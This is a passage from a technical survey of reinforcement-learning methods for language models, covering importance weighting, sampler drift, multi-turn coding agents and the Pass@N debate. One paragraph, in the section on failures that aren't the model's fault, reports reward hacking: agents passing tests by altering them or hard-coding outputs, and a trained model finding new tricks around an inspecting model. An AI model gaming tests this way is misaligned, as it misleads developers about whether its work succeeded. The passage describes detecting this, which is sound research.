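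CISPO caps the weight instead, so a token beyond the limit still contributes to the gradient with the maximum weight. GSPO takes the T-th root of the whole answer's ratio and clips entire answers. An answer of 1,000 tokens that is five times as likely under the current model gets a weight of only 5<sup>1/1000</sup>, or 1.0016. This weight corrects almost nothing, so GSPO works mainly by choosing which answers to leave out. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that CISPO and GSPO both lead to a clearly higher final pass rate than DAPO, which clips single tokens as PPO does.

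*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents CTPO, which weights token t by the product of the ratios up to t. The ratios of later tokens average to 1 and don't affect how likely the current model is to reach token t, so including them only adds noise. The gradient estimate is unbiased if the advantage of every token is exact.

The table gives the standard deviation of the log weights, before any clipping, for the example with s = 0.05 and 1,000 tokens.

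| Weight | Method | At token 100 | At token 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the whole answer | exact correction | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Product of ratios up to the token | CTPO | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| The token's own ratio | PPO, GRPO, CISPO | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| T-th root of the whole answer's ratio | GSPO | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |

CTPO helps most at the start of an answer. At token 100 the effective sample size is 78% of the batch instead of 8%, but by the last token it has fallen to 8%. CTPO therefore also clips, with limits that widen in proportion to √t. In practice it also uses the final reward as every token's advantage. That reward depends on a continuation that the sampler generated, so some of the bias returns. On maths problems with a Python tool, CTPO scored higher on average than GRPO and GSPO with both a 4-billion and a 14-billion-parameter model.

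Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, went further and stopped scaling gradients by the importance ratio. In GRPO, this ratio both scales a token's gradient and determines whether it is clipped. With two updates per batch on the Countdown number puzzle, removing the scaling made almost no difference, but removing the clipping made training unstable.

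Their method, LGPO, uses no ratio. Dropping it avoids computing the older model's probabilities and cuts training time by about 18%. LGPO also skips answers the current model is already very confident in, those with a geometric mean token probability above roughly 0.86. Its average maths scores on two small models were 26.0 and 34.0, compared with 25.5 and 33.0 for GRPO. Zhang, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the ratio biases the gradient further. The ratio they removed compared old and new weights within the same training software, so the result doesn't show that numerical differences between programs are harmless.

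### How a constant reward can change the model

Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't bias the gradient estimate on-policy, because g averages to zero over the model's own answers. When another model wrote the answers, weighting them by the exact ratio keeps that average at zero, but weighting them by a capped ratio doesn't.

Take a prefix with only two possible next tokens, A and B. The current model gives A a probability of 0.5, and the sampler gives it 0.2. The gradient for A's logit is +0.5 when the sampled token is A and −0.5 when it is B. The exact ratios are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for A and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for B. If every answer earns a reward of 1, the average update to A's logit is:

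- With exact ratios, 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.
- With ratios capped at 2, 0.2 × 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.5 = −0.05.
- With no ratios, 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.3.

A constant reward contains no information, so the model shouldn't change. But training with capped ratios lowers A's probability towards the sampler's. Adding 10 to every reward would make this false update eleven times as large.

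Marek and Ryabinin call this effect drift. Without ratios, the average update at a prefix splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,g_t] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[g_t] + \text{Cov}_\mu(R,\,g_t)$$

where g<sub>t</sub> is the gradient of the token's log-probability. The covariance captures which tokens led to higher rewards. The other term is the drift, and when rewards are positive it trains the model to imitate the sampler.

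After each update, the sampler receives a fresh copy of the trained weights, with the same kind of rounding error. If rounding always makes A less likely, each update lowers A's probability in the trained model, and the next sampler makes A even less likely. The error can keep growing this way, however small it was at first. Imitating a fixed sampler would do little damage, because the drift would stop once the trained model matched it.

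Subtracting the group's mean reward reduces the drift but doesn't remove it. The running maths problem has a pass rate of 0.3, so at the prefix with a value of 0.6 the average advantage is +0.3, and the model drifts towards the sampler. After the wrong minus sign, the average advantage is −0.12, and the model drifts away from the sampler.

Han and Hu prove that if each answer has a single ratio, the group mean removes the drift on average, even when the ratio is capped, because the drift is the same for all answers to a prompt. They also prove that some drift remains if each token has its own capped ratio, because the drift then differs from prefix to prefix.

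Score centering removes the rest by subtracting the sampler's average of g<sub>t</sub> at each prefix. (Statisticians call g<sub>t</sub> the score.) In the two-token example without ratios, that average is −0.3, so the centred values are 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 for A and −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 for B. These average to 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0, so a constant reward has no effect on average. A perfect critic used as a baseline would have the same expected effect, but score centering needs no critic because it averages only over possible next tokens.

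The average requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. For 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens each, these probabilities would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store the 128 most likely tokens at each position and fill in the rest from the trained model. In their experiments this worked as well as the full calculation. Bai and colleagues got better results by drawing extra candidates for the next token from the sampler's distribution, which gives an unbiased estimate of the average.

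### Does removing the drift prevent collapse?

Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths while generating its answers at lower and lower precision. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, training was stable without a correction and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When they also stored the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and capped ratios reached 51%. In the harshest setting, with 8-bit integers and 4-bit storage, score centering reached 30%, capped ratios reached 12%, and all the other methods ended below 5%.

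They made the mismatch severe so that differences between the methods would show up in short runs. They expect milder mismatch to cause the same damage more slowly. A test on a 0.6-billion-parameter model supports this. Training with capped ratios was stable under the smallest amount of noise added to the sampler's weights, but collapsed after about 180 and 40 steps under the two larger amounts. Extending this pattern to long runs with ordinary rounding errors is still an extrapolation.

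Score centering doesn't correct the covariance, which still depends on the sampler's prefixes and continuations. This matters more when the sampler is old. When the sampler was refreshed only every 64 steps, score centering worked best combined with capped or masked ratios. Bai and colleagues found that score centering could fail on Countdown when refreshes were rare, even with an unbiased estimate of the average. They added a penalty for moving away from the sampler's next-token probabilities. At the longest refresh interval, the penalty together with capped ratios gave a final reward about 65 percentage points higher than score centering alone.

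Their theory also shows how such a penalty can remove the exponential dependence on length. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each token's probability by exp(A/β), where A is the token's advantage under the sampler, and then rescales. The advantages along an answer add up to the reward minus the pass rate, so their sum is at most 1. Rescaling never increases the product, so the ratio for the whole answer is at most e<sup>1/β</sup>, or 1.65 for β = 2, regardless of length. The coverage coefficient has the same limit, which grows quickly as the penalty gets weaker.

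### How old can the samples be?

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths with samples up to ten updates old, capping the probability ratio for the whole answer at 8. The effective sample size fell first, then the model moved sharply away from the sampler and its reward collapsed. With samples up to twelve updates old, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed on school maths under most existing remedies, including capping, masking and GSPO. Masking whole answers with extreme ratios discarded nearly all the samples. The small-model runs were a harsh test because they used GPUs known for large numerical differences between generation and training.

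Lowering the learning rate tenfold on the competition maths task made training more stable but slower and less accurate. Huang and colleagues instead multiply the learning rate by the square root of the effective sample size, measured as a fraction of its on-policy level. If that fraction falls to 9%, the learning rate falls to 30% of its normal setting. They also extend the variance-minimising baseline by weighting each answer by w²‖g‖², so answers with large ratios w count more.

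With both changes, training on samples up to ten updates old reached 71.6% on MATH-500 in 93 GPU-hours, compared with 72.0% in 134 GPU-hours for training that waited for fresh samples. The method remained stable with samples up to 128 updates old.

Huang and colleagues attribute collapse to variance, while Marek and Ryabinin attribute it to the bias from drift. Both may be right for the ratios they used. The ratio of a whole answer can have very high variance, but a group baseline removes its drift. The ratio of a single token has little variance, but drift remains after the ratio is capped.

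The number of updates since sampling is only a rough guide to the mismatch. When Piché and colleagues alternated between generation and training, training was stable with 32 updates per batch and diverged with 64. They also tested a system that generated and trained at the same time. Some of its tokens were older than any in the alternating runs, but most were recent, and its effective sample size was similar to that of an alternating run with 8 updates per batch.

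### The Qwen team's stability tests

In a December 2025 study that used hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, Zheng and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on answers of up to 32,768 tokens. They generated the answers in 8-bit precision and trained the model in 16-bit. With one update per batch, a plain policy gradient with token ratios was the most stable method and scored best. The ratios corrected only for the difference between the generation and training software in this case, but training quickly collapsed without them.

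Marek and Ryabinin had trained a model from the same family for 800 steps without trouble, using an 8-bit sampler and no correction. Their model's answers were much shorter, which may explain the difference, although the training data and other settings also differed.

Zheng and colleagues needed both clipping and a technique called routing replay when they made two or more updates per batch. Routing replay records which experts processed each token and reuses those experts during training. This makes the ratios much less erratic, but training then improves a slightly different model from the one that would choose its own experts.

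The best version of replay depended on how stale the samples were. With two updates per batch, it was better to replay the experts chosen when the training software first evaluated the answers, and with four or eight, it was better to replay those chosen by the generation software. With one update per batch, replay brought the two programs' probabilities closer together but didn't improve the scores. All the stable runs reached similar peak scores, so in this study the choice of correction mainly affected whether training stayed stable.

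The evidence on clipping is less consistent. Zhang, Kim and colleagues saw GRPO collapse on Countdown with one update per batch. The ratio is always 1 in that setting, so clipping never takes effect, and they blame the collapse on the lack of any limit on how far the model can move. Zheng and colleagues used a larger model and a different version of the policy gradient, and found that one update per batch was the most stable schedule.

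### More precision in the output layer

Reducing the mismatch at its source avoids the choice between bias and variance. The output layer is a good place to start because small errors in its logits change the token probabilities. The common 16-bit format bf16 stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. If two programs round the same logit to neighbouring values, the token's odds differ by 13%. With 32-bit numbers, the steps are about 65,000 times smaller.

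Khatri and colleagues computed this layer in 32 bits in both the generation and the training software of an 8-billion-parameter model. They fitted a curve to the pass rate on held-out maths problems during training, and the level at which the curve flattens out rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Both levels are extrapolated, but the difference is large for a change that leaves the reward, the data and the learning algorithm untouched.

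## What gets harder when the model acts through tools over many turns?

In the maths example, the model writes everything between the prompt and the reward. When a model acts as an agent, it writes text that ends in an action, such as running a command, opening a web page or operating other software. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the context before the model writes again. Each exchange is called a turn, and an agent may take hundreds of turns before it receives its only reward.

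### Tool outputs become part of the state

Let s<sub>k</sub> be the whole context at the start of turn k, a<sub>k</sub> the text that the model writes in that turn, and o<sub>k+1</sub> the tool's output. The probability of an episode with K turns is then

$$\Pr(\text{episode}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\; P(o_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k)$$

Nobody knows the environment's rule P in advance. It depends on files that the agent hasn't opened yet, and sometimes on chance, as when a live search engine changes its ranking. But P doesn't contain the weights θ, so it drops out of the gradient:

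$$\nabla_\theta \log \Pr(\text{episode}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

REINFORCE and GRPO need no model of the environment. The training program only has to exclude tool outputs from the loss, as *GLM-5* (2026) describes for the model of the same name.

Credit assignment suffers more. In plain text, the Q-value of a token is the value of the next prefix. With tools, the Q-value of an action is an average over everything the tool might return. Suppose an agent has a 0.3 chance of fixing a bug and looks up the error message on a live search engine. With probability 0.4 the results explain the bug and the value rises to 0.6, and otherwise it falls to 0.2. The Q-value of the search is 0.36, so its advantage is +0.06 whatever comes back. The value, however, has moved by +0.3 or −0.1. Over a whole episode, with V(s<sub>K+1</sub>) standing for the final reward,

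$$R - V(s_1) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A(s_k, a_k) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[V(s_{k+1}) - Q(s_k, a_k)\big]$$

The second sum is due to chance. It averages zero, but it adds noise to any method that estimates a turn's credit from the change in value, even if the critic is perfect. This noise is small in a sealed copy of a code repository, where the same command usually gives the same output, but it can be large on the open web.

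### A software-repair episode

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects such as Django. The agent receives a report and the project's code (*HE-SNR*, 2026). In each turn, it reasons, takes an action such as searching the code or editing a file, and reads the result. Hidden tests check the final patch.

*FC-SWE* (2026) gives the size of such episodes for Qwen3.5-4B. Late in a GRPO run, an attempt took 60.4 turns on average and contained 17,800 tokens written by the model, or about 295 per turn. One could go like this:

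- In turns 1 to 15, the agent reads files and reproduces the bug.
- In turns 16 to 30, it edits the wrong function, and its own test still fails.
- In turns 31 to 50, it finds the real cause and changes the code there.
- In turns 51 to 60, it runs more tests and submits the patch.

If the pass rate is 0.3 and the patch passes, subtracting the pass rate gives all 17,800 tokens an advantage of +0.7, including those in the 15 turns spent on the wrong function. If the noise scale grows in proportion to the number of tokens, as it did in the coin-flip example, this episode would need about 18 times as many samples as a 1,000-token answer for an equally accurate gradient.

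Other agents take similar numbers of turns. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the median SWE-bench episode had 39 to 42 turns for a 30-billion-parameter model and 70 to 74 for a 550-billion-parameter model. *SWE-Master* (2026) found that most solved episodes took 20 to 60 turns and that the success rate fell as the number of turns rose. Harder bugs probably take more turns, so the lower success rate doesn't mean that stopping earlier would help.

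The turn limit can grow during training. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) started with contexts of 65,000 tokens, then doubled both the context length and the turn limit. The reward was 1 or 0 depending on the test results, minus a penalty that grew with each turn beyond a threshold.

### Uneven episodes

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives episode durations for agents working on software, terminal, mathematics and other tasks. The median episode took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% took over an hour. About one training step in five included at least one episode that had taken more than six hours.

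Waiting for every episode in a batch to finish would leave most of the hardware idle. Half of the episodes finish within 12 minutes, but if 2% last over an hour, a batch of 64 has a 73% chance of containing at least one that long. Adding machines doesn't help much, because the extra ones also sit idle while the last few episodes finish (*WAR*, 2026).

Reflection therefore overlaps generation and training and updates the weights mid-episode, as PipelineRL does. On average, a token was five weight versions old when it reached training. The median KL divergence between the sampling and training policies, a measure of how much their token probabilities differ, was 0.00022 per token. About 40% of that divergence remained right after a restart, when the two policies had identical weights. If the token ratios varied independently, using exact importance weights for whole 17,800-token episodes would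 reduce the effective sample size to about 0.04% of the batch, by the earlier formula.

Developers disagree about which old episodes to keep. *GLM-5* describes dropping an episode if its oldest token is too many model versions behind. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that this throws away long episodes in which most of the text is recent, and uses the share of fresh tokens instead. If the limit is five versions and only the first five of 60 turns are older than that, the *GLM-5* rule drops the episode, while the *Solar Open 2* rule can keep it.

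Short episodes also finish first, so a program that trains on whatever is ready would start with mostly short ones. The Solar training system generates several batches' worth of episodes before its first update. It then groups finished episodes by length and draws from every group for each batch, taking the stalest first.

Reflection sets a deadline for each kind of task and discards episodes that miss it, which changes what the training estimates. Suppose half of the episodes use a slow method that succeeds 60% of the time, and half use a fast one that succeeds 20% of the time. The true pass rate is 40%, but if every slow episode misses the deadline, the measured rate is 20% and the better method is never rewarded. Episodes that run out of their token budget, however, stay in the data and get no reward for correctness, which trains the model to finish sooner.

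### Failures that aren't the model's fault

The machine that runs the agent's code can crash, and scoring the crash as a failed repair would penalise whatever the agent had done up to then. The GLM-5 developers record why each episode failed and exclude crashes of the environment. If more than half of a group's episodes remain, they repeat some of the valid ones to restore the group's size. Otherwise they drop the group. With three crashes in a group of eight, three of the remaining five episodes could count twice, which adds no information. Excluding an episode is a mistake if the agent's own command caused the crash, for example by using up the memory, because training then loses a useful example of what to avoid.

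Moving text between programs can cause an error that is harder to notice. The same string can often be split into tokens in more than one way. If the training software receives only the text and splits it again, it may compute probabilities for tokens that the model never chose. To avoid this, the GLM-5 system stores the original token IDs.

Long episodes also give the model more chances to pick a very unlikely token, which can ruin a command. Reflection samples only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 99%. Without this cutoff, an episode of 17,800 tokens could contain up to 178 tokens from the excluded tail. Training has to use the same shortened list of tokens at each position, or the cutoff creates another mismatch between sampling and training.

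The reward can also be wrong. An agent with access to the code can pass the tests by altering them or hard-coding the expected output. Reflection tests patches in a separate environment and has another model inspect those that pass. If that model detects cheating, the episode gets the same reward as a failure of equal length. The developers had to update the inspecting model's instructions during the run because the model being trained found new tricks.

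They also screen terminal tasks before training, keeping only those where a reference solution passes in all five runs and doing nothing fails in all five. This catches badly broken tasks, but a test that wrongly rejects a correct solution 10% of the time would still pass the screen with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%.

### Restarting in the middle of an episode

Kazemnejad and colleagues could estimate the value of an unfinished answer by generating new continuations from its text. Doing the same for an agent also requires restoring its environment, because its earlier actions may have changed files, started programs or logged in to websites. One option is to save a copy of the whole machine after every turn. Another is to repeat the earlier actions in a fresh copy, which works only if the tools return the same outputs. Neither option can undo actions that affect the outside world,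 such as placing an order in a real online shop.

Even with perfect copies, running nine continuations from each of 60 turns would produce 540 partial episodes with about 16,000 turns in total, roughly 270 times as many as in the original episode. If a full episode takes 12 minutes, assigning credit in that one episode would take about 54 hours of machine time.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAct*, made this affordable for two puzzle games that are easy to copy. In 2048, the player slides and merges numbered tiles, and in Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their 4-billion-parameter model needed three to six seconds per move, while a program making random moves could play over 1,000 continuations of 2048 in under three seconds. They used the random player as a Monte Carlo critic, meaning one that estimates values by averaging sampled outcomes. The GRPO version also branches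 the episode:

1. Play a game and store every position in a pool.
2. Draw positions from the pool and sample several moves from the model at each.
3. Score each move by its immediate reward plus the average result of the random continuations, and compare the moves within the group.

Each branch contains only one move by the language model. The value is biased because it measures random play, not the model's own.

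The critic improved both PPO and GRPO on the games used in training, but results on altered games were mixed. For models that had first learned from search-based examples, adding the critic to PPO raised the average number of boxes placed on unseen Sokoban levels from 0.90 to 1.18. On a version of 2048 with different starting tiles, it lowered the score from 6,249 to 5,818.

In Sokoban, ten random continuations per position worked better than 100 or 1,000. One possible reason is that the random player ranks some moves wrongly, so a more precise estimate would train the model more consistently towards the wrong move. Yu and colleagues suggest instead that the rare successes get diluted in a larger average, but a larger average measures the expected difference between two moves more precisely without shrinking it.

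This method needs a fast simulator and a task in which random play sometimes earns a reward, but random commands would almost never repair a bug.

### Critics for whole turns

Treating each turn as one action gives a critic far fewer values to learn. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of this approach for language models, and it trains at two levels. A critic learns the value of each complete message by bootstrapping from the next turn, using data from all past episodes. The language model then learns to write each message token by token, and the reward at the end of the message is the critic's advantage for it. In the software-repair example, the critic would have to propagate a reward back through 60 turns instead of 17,800 tokens.

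Zhou and colleagues compared worst-case error bounds for the two kinds of critic. The bound for a token-level critic is larger by a factor of γ√L, where L is the maximum number of tokens in a message. With γ = 0.95 and L = 64, the factor is 7.6.

In a game of Twenty Questions with a GPT-2 model, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 episodes to reach a score for which PPO needed more than 100,000. Working with turns explains only part of this difference, because ArCHer also reuses old episodes, which PPO discards after each update. Even plain imitation of the best 10% of recent episodes beat PPO on the same amount of data. The messages were also short questions, which are much easier to evaluate than several hundred tokens of reasoning followed by a code edit.

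Splitting an episode into turns doesn't by itself improve credit assignment. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates apps and whose episodes are too long to train on as single sequences. Its developers train on one turn at a time, but they assign every turn the whole episode's advantage.

### States that come up again

Agents sometimes return to the same web page or room by different routes. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses these repeated visits to compare actions without a critic or extra episodes. Its method, GiGPO, samples eight episodes of the same task and groups the agent's actions by the state in which it took them. An action's advantage is the usual GRPO advantage of its episode plus the difference between the discounted reward that followed the action and the average for that state.

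Take an agent in a simulated shop that reaches the same search-results page three times across two episodes. In the first episode it opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. In the second it clicks "next page" and fails. With a discount of γ = 0.95 per turn, the calculation for that page is:

| Action | Discounted reward | Minus the average of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
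| Open the wrong item | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Click "next page" | 0 | −0.60 |

The order is right, but the mistake still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it in that episode. Correcting this would take more visits to the page, including some where the wrong item led to failure.

Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, and WebShop, which simulates an online shop. The table gives success rates for two sizes of Qwen2.5, using the version of GiGPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

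| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% |

The extra calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration. Removing either part of the advantage lowered the success rate clearly.

When states recur, a table of values can again get several samples for some of its entries. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the distinct states came up at least twice in a group of episodes. GiGPO uses only part of this benefit because it scores each action from the rest of that action's own episode. Unlike the bootstrapping that Cheikhi and Russo analysed, it doesn't pool data from different episodes that later reach the same state.

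Some of the repetition also came from poor play. Early in training, over 20% of the states came up ten times or more, often because the agent was going in circles. Later, most states came up six to eight times, about once per episode, because all eight episodes followed much the same path. If the agent also takes the same action in a state each time, there are few different actions to compare.

Software repair produces fewer exact matches between states, since two agents rarely make identical edits. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that GiGPO needs a rule for deciding when two states are equivalent. A strict rule finds few matches because a different timestamp in the output is enough to make two states differ. A loose rule might match the states of two agents viewing the same file, even though only one has fixed the bug elsewhere. Feng and colleagues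 suggest matching states by approximate similarity but leave this to future work. Where no states match, GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

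## Can training reach answers the pretrained model almost never gives?

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model samples during training. Researchers disagree about how much this limits what the model can learn. Some think training mostly raises the probability of answers the pretrained model could already give, while others think it can extend the set of problems the model solves.

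A language model assigns every token a probability above zero, so in principle it can give any answer. The disagreement is over how rarely the pretrained model can give an answer and still learn to give it often, and how many samples must fail before a problem counts as unsolved.

### How Pass@1 can rise while Pass@1024 falls

Both sides rely mainly on Pass@N, the share of problems solved by at least one of N sampled answers. If p<sub>x</sub> is the pass rate on problem x, then

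$$\text{Pass@}N = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - (1-p_x)^N\right]$$

The pass rates are unknown, so researchers draw n ≥ N answers per problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the probability that N answers picked from those n include a correct one:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{N} \Big/ \binom{n}{N}$$

The table shows two made-up benchmarks with two problems each, before and after training.

| | Pass rates before | Pass rates after | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
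|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 0.3 and 0.005 | 0.6 and 0 | 15% → 30% | 99.7% → 50% |
| Benchmark B | 0.3 and 0.00001 | 0.6 and 0.001 | 15% → 30% | 51% → 82% |

The easier problem is almost certain to be solved within 1,024 attempts, both before and after training, so doubling its pass rate raises only Pass@1. The harder problem has little effect on Pass@1 but determines the change in Pass@1024. In general, Pass@N is most sensitive to problems with pass rates around 1/N.

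Guessing can distort the measure. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. On a test with four answer options, the same number of random guesses per question would almost certainly include the right answer to every question.

### The evidence for sharpening

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths, code and visual problems. The reinforcement-trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the pretrained models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the pretrained version of a 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

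Qwen2.5-7B was also trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 others. Each training step used 128 prompts, with eight answers per prompt.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
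| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the decline at 256 attempts came after step 150, when Pass@1 on the test problems had nearly stopped improving. By step 450 the run had gone through each training problem about 29 times, so part of the decline may come from repeating a small set of problems. Five other algorithms scored between 67.0% and 69.7% at 256 attempts on the test problems, close to the pretrained model's 69.1%.

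A trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 problems on AIME 2024, and its pretrained version solved those 19 and four others. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the hardest problems. The pretrained model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. It also assigned a high probability to the trained model's answers, but they tested this on only two problems.

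*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 school maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right only after training. The pretrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples. However, its average pass rate on them was 23.5%, so its correct answers were not very rare.

### Longer training and harder problems

The best-known reply is ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues on prolonged reinforcement learning. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL argues that long training can teach a model to solve some problems that the pretrained model fails even after extensive sampling. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) combines the two positions. It proposes that early training exploits answers that already work, which can narrow coverage, and that prolonged training then widens coverage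 through exploration.

Training time alone can't explain the difference, because the model trained by Yue and colleagues got worse at 256 attempts as training continued. Chen, Zheng and colleagues saw the same decline in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), where they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth and the last pass, average Pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

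They also followed individual problems that the pretrained model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but the model lost more problems that it had been able to solve. A falling Pass@256 therefore doesn't show that training added nothing. They attribute the net loss to most updates going to problems the model can already solve. If one of eight answers is correct and the true pass rate is 1/8, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10<sup>-15</sup>. Further training on that problem can barely improve its Pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied.

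In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled everything the model had seen. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial maths problems that needed two to ten operations, then applied GRPO with 200,000 samples. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right, so a lucky guess at the final answer did not count.

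On problems with up to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised Pass@1 but not Pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model solved occasionally, raised Pass@128 by as much as 42 points on problems with up to 20 operations. Both sides can therefore be right about their own experiments. Standard maths benchmarks resemble the pretraining data, so the pretrained model can already solve most of their problems if it is sampled many times, while problems just beyond its range leave more room for improvement.

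### Gains and losses from the same training run

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both effects in the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 maths problems for 200 steps, with 512 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. The table compares the models before and after training.

| Task | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
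|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| BoxNet | Qwen | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
| MATH-500 | Gemma | 81.3% → 82.7% | 94.8% → 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Gemma | 24.4% → 27.8% | 80.0% → 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Gemma | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| BoxNet | Gemma | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

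Pass@1024 fell in five of the six maths comparisons. But it rose clearly for both models on BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving boxes to targets. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training raised its BoxNet pass@1024 further, to 67%.

The AIME changes are too small to show much, since each year's set has only 30 problems. Qwen's drop on AIME 2024 comes from two problems that the trained model never solved. In 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model had solved one of them three times and the other once. Qwen's rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two problems. The pretrained model never solved either, while the trained model solved one 24 times and the other once. Cheng and colleagues calculate that a model with no successes in 1,024 attempts at a problem could still have a pass rate of up to 0.29%.

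Two programming problems give stronger evidence. The first was to add up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The pretrained Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first. After training on maths and code, it failed all 1,024 times because every program was too slow. On the second problem, the same training raised the number of successes in 1,024 attempts from 0 to 74, which is a 25-fold increase even if the original pass rate was 0.29%.

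Most such gains must carry over from other prompts through the shared weights, rather than come from training on the problem itself. In the maths run, each training problem received about 34 responses, so a problem with a pass rate of 0.1% had about a 3% chance of getting a correct one. BoxNet wasn't in the training data. The lower bound based on the coverage coefficient leaves out this transfer because it concerns a single prompt.

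### Why 16 samples can't show that a route is new

Cheng and colleagues also compared how Qwen solved problems before and after the maths training. For each of 240 questions, they sampled 16 responses from each version and had another language model group them by their main strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 487 of the trained model's 3,840 responses, or 12.7%, used a strategy that didn't appear among the pretrained model's 16 responses to the same question.

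A route that the pretrained model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance (0.95<sup>16</sup>) of being missing from 16 samples. Suppose a model uses one route 80% of the time and four others 5% of the time each. On average, 16 samples from it contain 3.24 routes, the same number as in the experiment. If the unchanged model then writes another 16 responses, about 9% of them will use a route that was missing from the first 16. The right baseline for the 12.7% is therefore a figure like this 9%, rather than zero.

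The sampling settings can also keep rare routes from appearing. The comparison used a temperature of 0.7, which makes unlikely tokens less likely, and then excluded the least likely tokens, which together held about 5% of the probability at each step. Training used neither restriction. If a route begins with a token that has a probability of 2% and the only alternative has 98%, the route can appear during training but never in the comparison.

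Some shifts are still too large to be sampling noise. On one programming question, all 16 responses from the pretrained model compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 from the trained model used binary search. Training clearly made binary search more common on this question, but the pretrained model may have used it up to 17% of the time without it appearing in 16 samples.

### Entropy collapse

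The fall in the number of routes is one sign of a general loss of variety. Researchers usually measure variety by the entropy of the next-token distribution:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

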